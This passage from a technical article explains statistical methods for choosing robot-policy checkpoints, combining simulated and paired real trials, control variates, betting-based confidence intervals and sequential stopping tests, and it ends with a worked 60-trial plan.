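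Its ranking errors could still be large. When the arm had to put an apple in a bowl, the rank correlation was 0.83 but MMRV was 0.23, which means that each checkpoint's worst misranking was against one whose real success rate differed by 23 percentage points on average. In the simulated tests, the average was 3 points. Noise explains part of the difference, because a success rate from 30 rollouts has a standard error of up to 9 points. Adding successful rollouts of the final policy to the recordings cut MMRV to 0.07, but these rollouts may favour late checkpoints, whose actions most resemble the final policy's.

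A small experiment shows that RACE can distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. The researchers disturbed the actions of one policy that puts a lid on a box in two ways, keeping the average prediction error about the same. Small errors throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%. Larger errors at critical moments, such as aligning the lid, lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%. Mean squared error changed by 2.5% in both cases.

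That experiment disturbed the policy's output but did not change the test conditions, so it is not evidence that RACE can predict robustness. The score describes how a checkpoint acts in the recorded states. To learn how the checkpoint would perform on a slippery table, an engineer would need at least some recordings of successful runs on a slippery table.

Reinforcement learning has no demonstrations to use as references, but successful rollouts can take their place. In the simulated tests, RACE still had a rank correlation of 0.79 when the references were rollouts of a separately trained policy. However, all the policies in those tests had learned to copy the same kind of demonstration. In reinforcement learning, a policy can develop a new gait halfway through training, and a checkpoint that walks well with the new gait could score badly against recordings of the old one.

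### Correcting a simulated score with paired trials

RACE gives an order, not a success rate. A simulator gives a success rate that may be wrong, and a few real trials can measure the error if each has a simulated twin with the same objects, starting position and conditions. The corrected estimate is:

real performance ≈ mean simulated score + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds in 76% of 2,000 simulated scenes. The engineer picks 40 of the scenes at random and repeats them on the robot.

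| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 26 | 6 |
| Simulated failure | 0 | 8 |

In these 40 scenes, the checkpoint succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 65% on the robot, so the simulator overestimates success by 15 points. Subtracting this from the 76% simulated success rate on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 61%. This is lower than the 65% measured on the robot because the 40 scenes happened to be slightly easier than the full set. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 5.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the real trials alone.

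For choosing a checkpoint, the correction matters only if the simulator's error differs between candidates.

### How much simulation can save

The formula above applies the simulated adjustment in full, which adds noise if the simulator is a poor guide to individual trials. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, instead give it a weight, β, a technique called control variates. With R for real scores and S for simulated ones:

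estimate = mean R + β·(mean S over all scenes − mean S over paired scenes)

Setting β = 1 gives the earlier formula, and β = 0 ignores the simulator. If simulation is unlimited, the mean over all scenes has no noise, and the variance with n paired trials is

[ Var(R) − 2β·Cov(R, S) + β²·Var(S) ] / n

This is smallest when β = Cov(R, S)/Var(S). Substituting that value leaves

(1 − r²)·Var(R)/n

where r is the Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores across the paired trials. The real trials alone have a variance of Var(R)/n, so the simulator multiplies the variance by 1 − r².

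| Correlation between paired trials | Variance left | Real trials that 20 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 105 |

In the 40-scene example, the correlation r is 0.68 and the best weight β is about 0.8, so β = 1 is nearly as good. The weight matters more when the correlation is low. If real and simulated scores vary equally, β = 1 gives a worse estimate than the real trials alone whenever r is below 0.5.

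Savings in practice have been smaller than the table suggests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested an arm that had learned by imitation to put a tomato on a plate. The team gave it about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each object's real score was the average over five rollouts, and its simulated score was the average over 100. The correlation between real and simulated scores across objects was 0.72.

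With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16.0 points. Getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have taken about a third more real trials, so the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. At this correlation, the formula allows a reduction of up to about half. The researchers fixed the weight at 1 and used intervals that are guaranteed to be valid for small samples, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

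A second policy, a vision-language-action model, placed objects in a box from four starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulation reproduced the greater difficulty of that position but was of very little use for predicting which objects would cause a failure.

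### Why agreement between policies is not enough

The correlations in earlier sections compare policies, each averaged over many trials. Pairing trials helps only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes, which is much harder. Suppose each policy's success rate is the same in simulation as in reality, but the scenes where it fails in simulation are unrelated to those where it fails in reality. The correlation across policies is then 1, but the correlation between paired trials of any one policy is 0, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

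In the toy-packing study by Zhang, Sha and colleagues, the correlation across checkpoints was 0.944, but replays of the robot's recorded commands imply a correlation of only about 0.59 between individual outcomes.

Many policies also choose their actions partly at random, so even two real trials from the same start can end differently. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed in simulated and real trials, and by averaging 20 simulated rollouts from slightly shifted positions for each real trial.

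Luo and colleagues used a driving simulator that reconstructs scenes from the logs of real drives, and its measurements had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. They estimated the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated one, and 781 additional simulated drives. This estimate had 83% less variance than one from the 138 real drives alone. Matching its precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The number of simulations was the main limit, since even a perfect simulator could have removed only 85% of the variance with 781 additional simulations.

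The other case was a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed a speed command over two seconds, in 200 paired trials. The correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by less than 1%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62.

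According to the paper, getting the same improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by about 6%, which would have taken about 6% more real trials to achieve without simulation. For this robot, the engineer could have skipped the simulator and reported the average of the real trials with nearly the same result.

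### Few trials, or no pairs

With only a few pairs, the best weight is uncertain. In a test between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found that adding simulated samples could make control-variate intervals contain the true value less often. An engineer with 20 pairs should take the weight from earlier checkpoints or use a method that is valid for small samples.

Pairing may also be impossible, for instance when a robot walks over foam that nobody can reproduce in simulation. *X4Val* (2026) trains a network to predict real results from unpaired data, including data from earlier policies. Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that *X4Val*'s guarantee holds only for large samples.

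Before each real trial, their own method combines the predictions of several simulators to bet against every candidate value for the true success rate. The real result settles the bets, and a candidate drops out of the interval once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 20. Simulators that predict badly lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid because only real results count as evidence. With 30 or fewer real trials, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those of the methods they compared it with.

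### Stopping a comparison early

If one finalist is clearly better, the real trials can stop before the budget is used up. But repeating an ordinary significance test to decide when to stop has the same problem as SPOTA's repeated checks. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good checkpoints will appear to differ about 19% of the time.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the engineer looks at it. To test whether checkpoint B is better than checkpoint A, it starts at X = 1. After each pair of trials, one with each checkpoint, the engineer updates it:

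new X = X·(1 + ξ·(score of B − score of A))

Scores and ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer sets ξ before seeing the result. The test ends in favour of B when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5%. If B is no better than A, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

With ξ = 0.5 and pass-or-fail scores, X rises by half when only B succeeds, halves when only A succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. B needs eight wins if it has no losses, and ten if it has one.

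The number of real trials needed to compare two checkpoints depends on how much they differ. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding policy, saved after 10,000 and 80,000 updates. The early one succeeded in 28 of 50 real trials and the late one in 46. The paper's STEP procedure, a test for pass-or-fail results, would have ended the comparison after 19 trials of each.

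They also compared two vision-language-action models, which succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials. STEP did not detect a difference between them, and the researchers estimate that detecting a difference of this size requires a budget of 500 trials per policy. Late checkpoints from one run are more likely to resemble this pair than the towel-folding pair.

Giving partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to compare checkpoints. In five real manipulation tasks with a budget of 500 trials, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues needed 286 trials when they scored completed subtasks and 376 when they applied STEP to success alone. The partial-credit test accepts any bounded score, so for a walking robot it could use the distance covered before a fall. However, the checkpoint with the most average progress doesn't always finish most often, so the engineer should decide beforehand which measure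 matters.

Comparing three finalists takes three pairwise tests, and each could produce a false winner by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by three, which raises the threshold for X from 20 to 60. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by passing a settled pair's share of the error rate to the remaining pairs. It also lets a simulator's ranking guide the initial split, without affecting the test's validity. On a towel-folding task, using a video simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.89 with real ones reduced the number of real trials only from 204 to 195.

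### A plan for 60 real trials

Suppose simulation has produced a shortlist of three checkpoints, and the engineer has 60 real trials to choose between them.

1. Before the first trial, draw 25 scenes at random from the conditions that the robot will meet, and write down the rules that follow.
2. Run all three checkpoints in the first ten scenes, which takes 30 trials. Change the order from scene to scene so that wear on the robot affects them equally.
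3. Drop any checkpoint with at least four fewer successes than the leader.
4. Divide the other 30 trials equally among the checkpoints that remain, using the same scenes for each.
5. Update X for every pair after each scene. Stop early if one checkpoint reaches 60 against each remaining rival. Otherwise, deploy the one with the most successes.

The third rule rarely drops a good checkpoint. If all three checkpoints truly succeed 80% of the time, each has less than a 5% chance of being dropped. If the best succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time, the rule drops the weaker one about 60% of the time.

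Here is one possible outcome, with invented results:

| Checkpoint | Iteration 2,000 | Iteration 3,000 | Iteration 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 scenes | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Next 15 scenes | 13 | 10 | Dropped |
| Total | 22 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 4 of 10 |

In the 25 scenes on which both finalists were tested, the 2,000-iteration checkpoint alone succeeded in six, and the 3,000-iteration checkpoint alone succeeded in two. With ξ = 0.5, X is 1.5⁶ × 0.5² = 2.8, far below 60. The engineer can't conclude that the earlier checkpoint is better but should still deploy it, because it is probably the better one.

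If the true success rates were 90% and 80%, this guess would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 81% if every finalist had received 20 trials. Reaching a threshold of 60 would take roughly 200 trials of each, even with the best ξ.

Selection bias probably makes the winner's 88% success rate too high. A team that also has to decide whether the robot is fit to deploy should keep 20 of the 60 trials to test the winner in new scenes. Each finalist then gets 15 trials instead of 25, and the chance of picking the better of two checkpoints with true success rates of 90% and 80% falls to about 78%. The 20 trials give an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate, but the uncertainty is large. For example, 18 successes would give a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. Pairing these trials with simulated ones would narrow the interval, provided that earlier tests have shown the simulator can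 predict the outcomes of individual trials.
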